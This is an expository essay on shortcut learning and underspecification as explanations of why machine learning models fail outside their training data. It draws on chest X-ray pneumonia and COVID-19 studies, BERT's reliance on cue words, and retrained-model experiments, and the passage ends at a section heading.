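# Shortcut learning and underspecification as explanations of machine learning failure

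## What it means to explain a model's failure by its cause

Shortcut learning and underspecification both try to explain why machine learning models commonly score well in developers' tests but make many more errors in use. The shortcut explanation is that the model came to rely on a feature that predicts the right answer only in the data it learned from. The underspecification explanation is that the training procedure could have returned many models with equally good test scores, and did not ensure that it returned a sound one. Medical researchers use both terms. A 2026 review of cancer imaging, *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, accepts underspecification as correct but treats shortcut learning as the more mechanistic explanation.

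Shortcut learning and underspecification are both claims about what causes a model to fail. Their practical value to a hospital deciding whether to use a model depends on whether they let anyone predict that the model will fail there.

### A pneumonia classifier changes hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from one hospital system, then tested them on X-rays from others. Their 158,323 images came from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

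The training data are the labelled images from which a model learns. The training distribution is the population those images come from, here the patients of a particular hospital as its machines and staff recorded them. At Mount Sinai and the NIH, Zech and colleagues used 70% of patients for training, 10% for tuning the model's settings and 20% for testing. Scoring the model on the test group, whose patients are new to it but come from the same population, is an in-distribution test. Scoring it on another hospital's X-rays is an out-of-distribution test. Distribution shift is any difference between the training population and the one where the model is used, whether in the patients, the scanners or the doctors' labelling habits.

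The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Trained at | Tested at home | Tested elsewhere | Statistically clear drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 (Indiana) | No |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | Yes |
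| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 (Indiana) | No |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) | Yes |

The pooled model scored highest on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but its score also fell the most on images from elsewhere. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network can identify the hospital from the image. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Within either hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients, the pooled model did about as well as the models trained on a single site, with AUCs of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

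Zech and colleagues then manipulated the suspected cause by drawing sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in the hospitals' pneumonia rates. A model trained with equal rates did as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, the model's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The researchers could not rule out other hospital-specific influences, but this is stronger evidence than a drop in score alone, because the failure appeared when they introduced its supposed cause.

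A model depends on its training pipeline as well as its data. The pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a chosen model, including the network's design, its starting weights, the order of the training images, and the rule for stopping. Several of these steps involve random choices, which are fixed in a given run by a number called the random seed. Changing the seed produces a somewhat different model from the same images. The division of patients into groups is also random. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report a COVID-19 classifier with an AUC of 0.76 on its own test set and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution. One way they explored this gap was to redraw the training split 200 times.

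### Sorting by symptom, sorting by cause

Lists of AI failures often sort them by observable symptoms, such as a wrong label or an error rate that is higher for one group of people than for another. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies of software that reads screening mammograms, covering 447,676 examinations. Five reported errors as false positives and false negatives. Only one looked at cancers marked in the wrong place, and only one at images the software could not process. A screening programme can use such counts to estimate harm, but not to work out why the software missed a tumour or where it is likely to miss more.

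The same failure can also have different causes. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a model that outlines lesions on brain scans and does worse at a new hospital. The scanner, the patients, or the way radiologists draw the outlines may differ. The remedy depends on the cause. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a correction that works for a change of scanner will fail when the disease has become rarer or more common.

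Classifying failures by cause is not always more useful, though. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* taxonomy (for goals, methods and failures) sorts publicly reported incidents by technical cause, and the most frequent entry among its known causes is "Generalization Failure", with 68 incidents. That label nearly restates the symptom, because it doesn't specify when a model will fail to generalise. The difficulty is partly a lack of evidence. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) point out that outsiders seldom know exactly what went wrong inside a system, so experts must infer it from press reports. In their first 41 incidents, annotators marked about half of the labels as "potential" rather than "known".

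Even a detailed account of mechanisms may help only after a failure has happened. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 silent failures in a single personal-assistant system built on language models. Wu first sorted them by the component that broke, found that this had no predictive value, and sorted them by mechanism instead. Yet in an audit of 15 incidents, the system's automated checks had prevented none from happening the first time, but blocked 87% from recurring.

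### Slips of action

Psychologists who study human error have a more useful kind of class, which groups errors by their cause. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, including many in which people did something they had not intended. Earlier researchers had classified errors as omission, commission or substitution. Norman objected that these categories do not explain the mechanism, and instead sorted slips by their presumed source. One such class is the capture error, in which a familiar sequence of actions takes over from a similar but less practised one. Norman gives the example of driving to the fish store along a route that is almost the same as the route home. If the intention to turn off is not active enough at the critical junction, the driver goes home instead.

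James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls such slips strong habit intrusions and puts them at about 40% of all absent-minded slips. Reason names four situations that make them likely:

- a new goal requires a departure from a routine;
- changed local conditions require a familiar sequence to be modified;
- a person enters a familiar place with their mind elsewhere;
- the surroundings share features with very familiar ones.

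In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. The error can be classified as an omission, because the driver failed to stop. It can also be classified as a strong habit intrusion, because a condition had changed on a well-practised route, and a depot manager can look for that combination in the next day's roster. The manager would also pick out many journeys that end safely, because these conditions raise the risk of an accident but don't identify which trip will be fatal.

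This is harder to apply to machine learning. Anyone at the depot could have said which bus the driver usually drove. The nearest equivalent to that habit in a neural network lies in its numerical weights, and someone has to discover it before they can list the conditions under which it will cause errors.

### Two features, two hospitals

An invented example shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose that half the patients X-rayed at a hospital have pneumonia, and that a classifier can read two features off each image. One is a sign in the lung tissue that agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases, at this hospital and at others. It is a core feature, meaning one that the designers intend the model to use and that stays predictive across the intended sites. The other is a marker left on the image by the hospital's routine, such as a text label from a particular ward. It is a spurious feature,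 because it agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases at this hospital but is no better than chance at a new one. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two features' errors are independent.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Home hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both features right | 855 | 450 |
| Only the marker right | 95 | 50 |
| Only the lung sign right | 45 | 450 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 50 |
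| Correct if the model follows the marker | 950 | 500 |
| Correct if the model follows the lung sign | 900 | 900 |

The choice between the two features matters only for the 140 home patients on whom they disagree. The marker is right for 95 of them and the lung sign for the other 45, so the most accurate rule for home patients that anyone can build from these features is to follow the marker every time. That rule scores 95% at home and 50% at the new hospital, while the lung-sign rule scores 90% at both. Nothing has gone wrong in the training, because a procedure that selects for the highest home accuracy will arrive at the marker rule when it has plenty of data.

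How bad the failure looks depends partly on the measure. Many classifiers return a graded score instead of a yes or no, and they can still use the lung sign to rank patients who share the same marker. The best such classifier in this example would have an AUC of 0.99 at the original hospital and 0.70 at the new one, which is poor but well above chance.

If both features instead agree with the diagnosis in 100% of cases at the home hospital, the two rules give the same answer for every home patient, so a larger training set or a longer in-distribution test cannot tell them apart. At the new hospital, the marker rule's accuracy again falls to 50%, while the lung-sign rule's stays at 100% if the sign remains as reliable as it was. Something other than the data must then determine which rule the pipeline returns. It may be the random seed or the pipeline's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads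 a learning procedure to select one rule over another when both fit the data.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the marker is the better predictor on data like the training data, ten retrained models will all tend to follow it, so comparing them reveals little. The developers would have to change the data or hide the marker. If the marker and the intended feature predict equally well, retrained models may differ, and developers could identify the ones that use the intended feature by testing them on a handful of X-rays where the two features point to different diagnoses. Shortcut learning and underspecification can also both explain one model's failure, because a model that follows the marker is still using a shortcut even if the intended feature predicted equally well.

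### What a forecast can be about

Somebody who claims to know the cause of a failure might use it to answer any of four questions:

- Will the model fail at this site?
- Which of several models will fail?
- On which inputs will it fail?
- By how much will its performance fall?

An answer counts as a prospective prediction only if the forecaster fixes it before seeing any result from the deployment.

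Whether a model will fail depends on how failure is measured. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. For one network, the average AUC across shared findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably cleaner, and fell only slightly at Stanford, from 0.857 to 0.824. But the same network's sensitivity for edema, the share of true cases it flagged, fell from 0.424 to 0.008 at Stanford. It still ranked edema patients well, but the cut-off score chosen at the NIH no longer suited the new images.

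Choosing between models is a separate problem, since the model that performs better on data like its training data may perform worse on data from another source. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports that two networks switched rank in this way when they were moved from Stanford's X-rays to a Boston hospital's. Heat maps suggested that one network concentrated on the upper right lung, where cases of collapsed lung at Stanford tended to show. That is a plausible shortcut, but the researchers proposed it as an explanation after they had observed the reversal.

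Predicting errors on single inputs has proved harder. Chapagai and colleagues found that between 47% and 66% of their models' positive findings were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so a case-by-case warning would have been useful. They tested whether heat maps of the image regions behind each decision could provide one, but adding the maps to the model's own confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011 AUC. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tries to estimate how much performance a model loses when the scanner or patient population changes.

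Forecasts of failure should be judged on false alarms as well as hits, because anyone who predicts failure everywhere will never miss one. In the five comparisons by Zech and colleagues, a blanket warning is right three times and unsupported twice. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a real but moderate drop there could have gone unnoticed.) A systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, cited in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, gives a rough base rate. In that review, 81% of the algorithms did worse on outside data, but only about a quarter lost 0.1 of AUC or more. A forecaster who knows nothing about causes could therefore predict some loss every time and be right in about four cases out of five, but predicting a large loss every time would be wrong in about three out of four. Forecasts based on knowledge of the cause have to improve on both of these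 results.

False alarms also do harm. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, five model configurations trained on Boston X-rays lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC on images from two other institutions, so a warning of serious failure could have kept usable models out of service. Reason adds that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems. An alarm that responds to distribution shift itself would be especially prone to false alarms. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a classifier that identified with near-perfect accuracy which of several public datasets an X-ray came from, so such an alarm could go off at almost every new hospital, including those where the model works as well as it did at the original one.

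## The shortcut account: models learn features that only predict in the training data

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures that researchers had treated as separate have the same origin. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass miss them on a beach. Amazon built a hiring tool that favoured men, and removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues argued that in such cases the model follows a rule that scores well in its developers' tests but differs from the rule the developers intended.

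### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by starting with every decision rule a model could follow and discarding rules in stages. They illustrate this with a toy task of telling a picture of a star from a picture of a moon.

| Set of rules | What a rule must do to belong | A rule that gets no further |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | Nothing | Answer "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel |
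| Rules that fit the training data | Be right on the training images | Memorise the training images one by one |
| Rules that pass the in-distribution test | Also be right on new images from the same population | Answer by the shape's position |
| The intended rule | Also be right on images from other populations | None: answering by shape passes every stage |

A rule that fits the training images but fails on new images of the same kind is overfitted, and an in-distribution test detects this. A shortcut also works on those new images, so it passes the test. Geirhos and colleagues name three rules for the toy task that would all pass: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. To tell the three apart, researchers have to change the images so that the rules give different answers, for example by moving the shapes or varying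 their size.

### The star-and-moon experiment

Geirhos and colleagues made 4,000 training images, half with a star and half with a moon. The stars appeared only in the top right and bottom left quarters of the image, and the moons only in the other two. They trained two kinds of neural network on these images, then tested both on 2,000 images in which either shape could appear anywhere.

The first was a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 51.0% on the test, about the same as guessing. The second was a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. It scored 100% on both.

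The position rule that the first network learned is not especially simple, because it combines height and side. Half the shapes on the left of the canvas are stars, and so are half the shapes at the top, so neither height nor side is enough alone. A person would find shape much easier, but a network with a separate weight for each pixel has direct access to position, while a star in one corner has no pixels in common with a star in another. The convolutional network averaged its filters' responses over the whole canvas, which discards most of the information about position.

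The network could have reached its perfect score by counting white pixels rather than learning shape, because the test changed only the position of the shapes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a test with random sizes would expose a pixel-counting rule.

### An opportunity in the data and a learner that takes it

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two causes. The first is an opportunity in the data, a feature that lets a model get the right answers in an unintended way. Many opportunities arise naturally. Cows, for example, mostly stand on grass. A larger dataset collected in the same way will contain the same relationship, so they expect more data alone to leave most opportunities in place.

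Shortcut learning also depends on how the model combines features. Standard training rewards a classifier for telling the classes apart, so it can use any feature that does this on the training data. It doesn't need to represent what an elephant is. Given a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, standard networks classify it as an elephant. Texture is a real property of elephants, but the networks wrongly treat it as enough to identify one.

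Whether a network learns such a rule depends on its inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources of this bias, including the training data, so their use of the term is broader than the one introduced earlier.

- **Architecture.** Convolutions make position harder to use, as they did with the stars and moons.
- **Training data.** Researchers have reduced networks' reliance on texture by altering the training images to block that shortcut.
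- **Loss function.** This is the quantity that training tries to minimise. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.
- **Optimisation.** The standard procedure for adjusting the weights favours simple functions. Large adjustments favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones leave room for complicated patterns and memorisation.

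The list gives places to look for a cause, but it does not rank features. Geirhos and colleagues write that networks always learn the easiest solution, but also that strong claims about the interaction between training method and architecture are possible only in simple cases. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out which of several features a given network will rely on.

### Pneumonia: the hospital's traces in the image

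The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues shows how much a shortcut can raise a model's test performance. In their most extreme constructed dataset, pneumonia was 99 times as common among Mount Sinai patients as among NIH patients (9.9% against 0.1%). A model trained on this dataset had an AUC of 0.899 on test images from those two hospital systems but 0.641 on images from Indiana. When the two rates were equal, the AUCs were 0.739 and 0.732.

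To learn how a network could recognise the hospital, the researchers divided each image into 49 regions and measured how strongly each region indicated one hospital system. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side.

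Another network detected differences within a single hospital, sorting 6,254 of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency images with their colours inverted.

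Nobody had specified these features beforehand. Statisticians have long known that the source of the data can be confounded with the outcome, and Zech and colleagues constructed datasets to test that hypothesis. But they did not fix an analysis plan in advance. They planned the hospital-recognition tests after comparing the pneumonia models across sites, and they noticed the differences between departments only when they went through images by hand.

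### COVID-19: a suspicion stated in advance

In 2020, researchers rushed to build models that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) audited models of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to their department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), they doubted the models because data on the new disease were so scarce that developers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. A model could then score perfectly by recognising the source. The researchers call this worst-case confounding, and Janizek notes that the usual statistical corrections do not work when source and diagnosis are perfectly associated.

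The researchers trained networks on a dataset assembled in the same way as those in the published papers, then tested them on held-out images from that dataset and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. They had suspected that accuracy would fall on the second dataset, and the Allen School reports that it was half as high. They also trained models on the second dataset, whose images came from a single region and which they presumed to be less prone to confounding. Contrary to their expectation, those models lost just as much accuracy on outside images.

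The researchers used saliency maps, a type of heat map, to look for the parts of the image the model would use, because knowing that it could recognise the source did not tell them this. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text markers, the corners of the image or the patient's diaphragm.

Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes two of the experiments in which the researchers altered the images. In one, they used generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa, and the classifiers usually misclassified the altered images. In the other, they swapped the written text between a positive and a negative X-ray and found that the models' performance depended on this text.

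*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) also reported high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones, and attributed the gap to features such as differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning. Haynes covered up parts of the image to measure how much COVID-19 classifiers depended on areas outside the lungs. Models first trained on other chest X-rays depended on those areas less than models first trained on everyday photographs, and lost less accuracy on new datasets.

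### Arguments: the word "not"

The third case involves text. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which a model is given a claim and a reason for it and has to choose between two warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people are free not to use it, and the two warrants are that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that they all do.

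The language model BERT scored 77% in the best of 20 runs with different random seeds, only three percentage points below people without training in argument. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the items require knowledge of the world that BERT had not been given. They examined the items that were easy for BERT and saw that it was using cue words, especially "not". To measure the effect, they retrained BERT with parts of each item removed. Without the claim and the reason, an item contains no argument, so a model that understood arguments would have to guess.

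They also built a mirrored test set by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct.

| What BERT was given | Original test, median run | Original test, best run | Mirrored test, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% | 53.3% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% | 50.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% | 50.2% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% | 51.8% |

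Niven and Kao conclude that cues account for all of BERT's success. They start from its 71% accuracy with the warrants alone, then add four points for cues in the reasons and two for cues in the claims, for a total of 77%. This sum is rough, because it combines the best runs of separately trained models. The mirrored test is much better evidence. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant in both copies of an item, so it will get one right and one wrong, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. BERT's median accuracy with the full input was 50.5%.

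The word "not" is only part of the explanation. In the whole dataset, it appears in just one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and choosing that warrant is right 61% of the time. In the test set, the same strategy is right only 52% of the time, far too low to explain a score of 71%. Niven and Kao describe "not" as the strongest of many cues. They found that BERT relied on it less than simpler models did because BERT had also learned when to ignore it.

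In this case, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues had already identified the feature in *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), which reported on a competition in which 21 earlier systems attempted the same test. All the systems solved the same 32 items, and the correct warrants in those items contained a negation. Habernal and colleagues traced the pattern to the way they had built the dataset. Crowdworkers had written the wrong warrant first and then changed it as little as possible to produce the right one, often by negating it. The organisers suggested doubling the test set with opposite claims and switched warrants, as Niven and Kao later did in their mirrored test. In *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), the paper on their own entry to the competition, Niven and Kao had reported that removing the claim lowered their model's accuracy only from 64.43% to 60.60%, and they suspected that the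 model was not learning the intended task.

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a prediction made in advance. Before anyone published BERT's score, Habernal and colleagues had identified the feature, its origin and a test that would penalise models for using it. But they warned about a specially built test rather than a deployment, and they did not say how far any model's score would fall.

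In an earlier paper, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), the same team added opposite claims to the training data, and their networks did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task just from which words occur. Niven and Kao's results suggest instead that the added claims had removed the word cues the networks depended on.

### Shortcuts after the first wave of cases

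The models in these cases are several years old, but the opportunities for shortcuts are in the data, and newer models often learn from the same image collections. In 2026, researchers proposed a collapsed-lung shortcut in Stanford's X-rays to explain a change in performance they had already seen, as with the metal tokens in the pneumonia study.

Some researchers now check a dataset for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes classifiers that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If one of these "detectives" can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, a diagnostic model could use that shortcut. The paper reports both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset that computer scientists had compiled, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals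 had curated.

In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* introduced AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a large X-ray collection and picks out images for a person to check. Its developers regard shortcut learning as a major reason why early COVID-19 imaging models were not fit for clinical use, and they warn that more data will not necessarily help. Both approaches can find a possible shortcut before a model fails, but they don't establish that a particular model has used it.

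### Is the explanation circular?

If a shortcut is defined as a rule that fails on data from elsewhere, an engineer who tells a hospital that its classifier failed because it learned a shortcut is giving a circular explanation.

Geirhos and colleagues' definition does invite this objection. Only an out-of-distribution test separates their shortcuts from the intended rule, and they concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". They also advise researchers never to credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would be an adequate explanation. Someone who applied both the definition and the advice without further evidence could explain any failure after it happened and would never find a counterexample.

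The shortcut explanation contains two claims, and researchers can check each without observing a failure. The first is that the model's output depends on a particular feature. Researchers can test this with only the model and some images from the original hospital, by altering the feature, leaving the rest of each image alone and seeing whether the output changes. The second is that the feature predicts the answer less well at the new hospital. They can test this without running the model, by counting how often the feature and the answer agree in a sample of the new hospital's patients.

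In the invented two-hospital example, switching the ward marker on every image would reverse all the answers of a model that follows the marker, but none of the answers of a model that follows the lung sign. If the model follows the marker, and the marker matches the diagnosis for only half the patients at the new hospital, the engineer could predict 50% accuracy there before running the model on any of the new images. The explanation is not circular, because this prediction could be wrong.

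The text swaps in the COVID-19 audit are an experiment of this kind. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend images in which two features point to different answers, such as the cat with the elephant's texture. Psychologists have long used similar controls with animals. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

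Such an experiment is easier to interpret when the alteration changes only one thing, as swapping a text label does. A generative network that makes a healthy chest resemble an infected one may change many things at once, including the lung tissue, so researchers can't tell from a reversed answer which change mattered. A negative result can also mislead. In the pneumonia study, a network could have still recognised the hospital after someone erased the metal token, because many other regions of the image also identified it. Researchers can also test only the features they think of.

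A model that relies on an unintended feature does not always fail at another hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is visible in many of the NIH X-rays that show the condition. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital where most of these patients have already been treated. Zech and colleagues point out that such models may generalise well and still have little clinical use. In an emergency department, where patients have yet to receive a tube, the model could miss the people who most need a diagnosis. Tests at ten more hospitals might not reveal the problem if their X-rays also came mostly from treated patients, but digitally removing the tube from a few images could reveal it at the first hospital.

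The result of an alteration test applies only to the trained model that researchers tested. DeGrave told Physics World that one published set of instructions can produce a range of models because training involves randomness, so the team audited hundreds of models. A hospital that finds its classifier ignores text markers would have to repeat the test if it retrained the classifier, even on the same images.

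## The underspecification account: testing cannot tell good models from bad ones

If a hospital retrains its classifier on the same images with a new random seed, the new model may match the old one in testing but behave differently on patients from elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training pipeline that allows this "underspecified" and identify the problem as a key reason models fail in use. Developers commonly treat models with the same test score as interchangeable, so chance partly decides which one they deploy.

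### The set of near-optimal models

The near-optimal set contains every model whose error rate on the whole training population is within a small margin of the lowest rate any available model can reach. An in-distribution test can show that a model belongs to this set, but it can't distinguish between the set's members.

Developers usually have requirements that the test doesn't check, for example that the model should also work on images from a new brand of scanner. When they retrain with different seeds, the results they see should depend on how many models in the set meet the requirement.

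| Near-optimal models that meet the requirement | Diagnosis | Expected result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | A good test score is enough | Every model works |
| Some | Underspecification | Models with the same test score behave differently |
| None | Structural failure | Every model has the same defect |

A failure is structural when the best-scoring model has to use the spurious feature. This happens in the first version of the invented two-hospital example, where the ward marker is right for 95% of home patients and the lung sign is right for 90%. The version in which both features are right for every home patient illustrates underspecification.

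Whether a test can separate the two rules depends on the difference in their accuracy and the number of patients tested. Suppose the lung sign were right for 94.5% of home patients. In a test on 1,000 patients, the difference between the two rules' scores would have a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test could not reliably separate them, but a test on 100,000 patients could.

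Retraining is also better at confirming underspecification than at ruling it out. If retrained models score the same in testing but behave differently elsewhere, the near-optimal set must contain different rules. If they all share a defect, the failure may be structural, or the pipeline's inductive bias may be leading every run to the same bad rule even though a good one would score just as well. For example, the fully connected network in the star-and-moon experiment might learn position instead of shape with every seed.

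### The epidemic example

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem using a standard epidemic model, which divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its two unknowns are β, the number of people each infected person infects per day while everyone else is still susceptible, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious.

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible. Each infected person then adds β new infections a day, and a fraction 1/D of infected people recover each day, so infections grow exponentially at the rate g = β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal g, but any pair of β and D with the same g fits them equally well.

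The later course of the epidemic depends on the reproduction number R, the number of people each infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. R equals βD, or 1 + gD. Infections peak when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/R, and the share infected at that moment is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. If g is 0.1 per day, cases double about once a week at first, but a short and a long infectious period lead to very different epidemics.

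| Days infectious (D) | Infections per day (β) | Reproduction number (R) | Still susceptible at the peak | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.243 | 1.7 | 59% | 10% |
| 28 | 0.136 | 3.8 | 26% | 39% |

By the time 1% of the population has been infected, the growth rate would have slowed to 0.0976 per day in the case with shorter infections and 0.0986 in the case with longer ones, a difference too small to detect in real case counts. When the model is fitted to early data, the peak it predicts therefore depends on arbitrary choices, such as the fitting procedure's starting values.

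More case counts from the same early weeks would not help much, but doctors could estimate D directly by following a few dozen patients to see how long they stayed infectious. Averaging the two forecasts would not help either, because it gives a peak of about 24%, which is wrong in both cases. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, argues more generally that when several contradictory causal models fit the data equally well, their average is rarely the right answer.

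### Experiments that changed only an arbitrary choice

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in working systems by training several copies of a model, usually changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies scored nearly the same in-distribution, then gave each a stress test, an evaluation of one required behaviour that the in-distribution test does not check.

One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on the ImageNet collection of everyday photographs. Their average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. D'Amour and Heller (2021), summarizing their work in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, point out that a copy's result on one kind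 of corruption may be a poor predictor of its result on another. They saw a similar pattern in a larger model pretrained on 300 million images, even though they varied the random seed only in the final stage of its training.

ImageNet classifiers were already known to do badly on corrupted images, so the random seed explains only part of the failure. All the copies lose accuracy on these images, and the seed determines how much more each one loses.

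The medical experiments had the same design. The researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera not in the training data. The models' AUCs differed more on this camera than on the ordinary test. Models that recognise skin conditions had stable overall accuracy across seeds, but their accuracy on particular skin types varied. Models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records differed in how much they relied on signs of the hospital's routines, such as the time of day an entry was made, rather than on the patient's physiology.

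Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many DNA variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so within one population, several variants can serve almost equally well as a marker for the same stretch of DNA. In another population, those variants may be less closely linked, so the choice of marker can affect the score's accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that differed only in which markers they used. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the training population and in another population was 0.135, so performance in the training population was a poor guide to which score to use elsewhere.

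They also found that language models built on BERT differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations, despite having similar test scores. The correlation between the models' outputs and the actual gender balance of occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that tested only for accuracy could have released a model from either end of that range.

### A hundred copies of BERT

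In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on the MNLI dataset. For each MNLI example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples.

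The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. HANS contains five types of sentence pair on which this word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, and guessing would be right half the time.

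| Type of sentence pair | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A single label for the whole model would hide differences between the types. On four types, the results look like underspecification, because the copies score almost the same on MNLI but range from far below chance to well above it on these types. On passives, all 100 copies have the same defect, as one would expect from a structural failure. The average is below 50% for every type, which suggests that the training favours the shortcut and the seed affects how strongly each copy follows it.

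All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and may have inherited their shared defect on passives from them, so the defect isn't enough to show whether the failure is structural. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the copies would have varied even more if someone had repeated the pretraining as well.

They attribute the variation to the many weight settings where training can end. If the learning procedure doesn't favor any of these over the others, small accidents determine which one it reaches. Later work supports this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences and the copies that failed lay in separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings within which a network can move without its error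 on the task rising much. The two groups had therefore learned distinct kinds of solution.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

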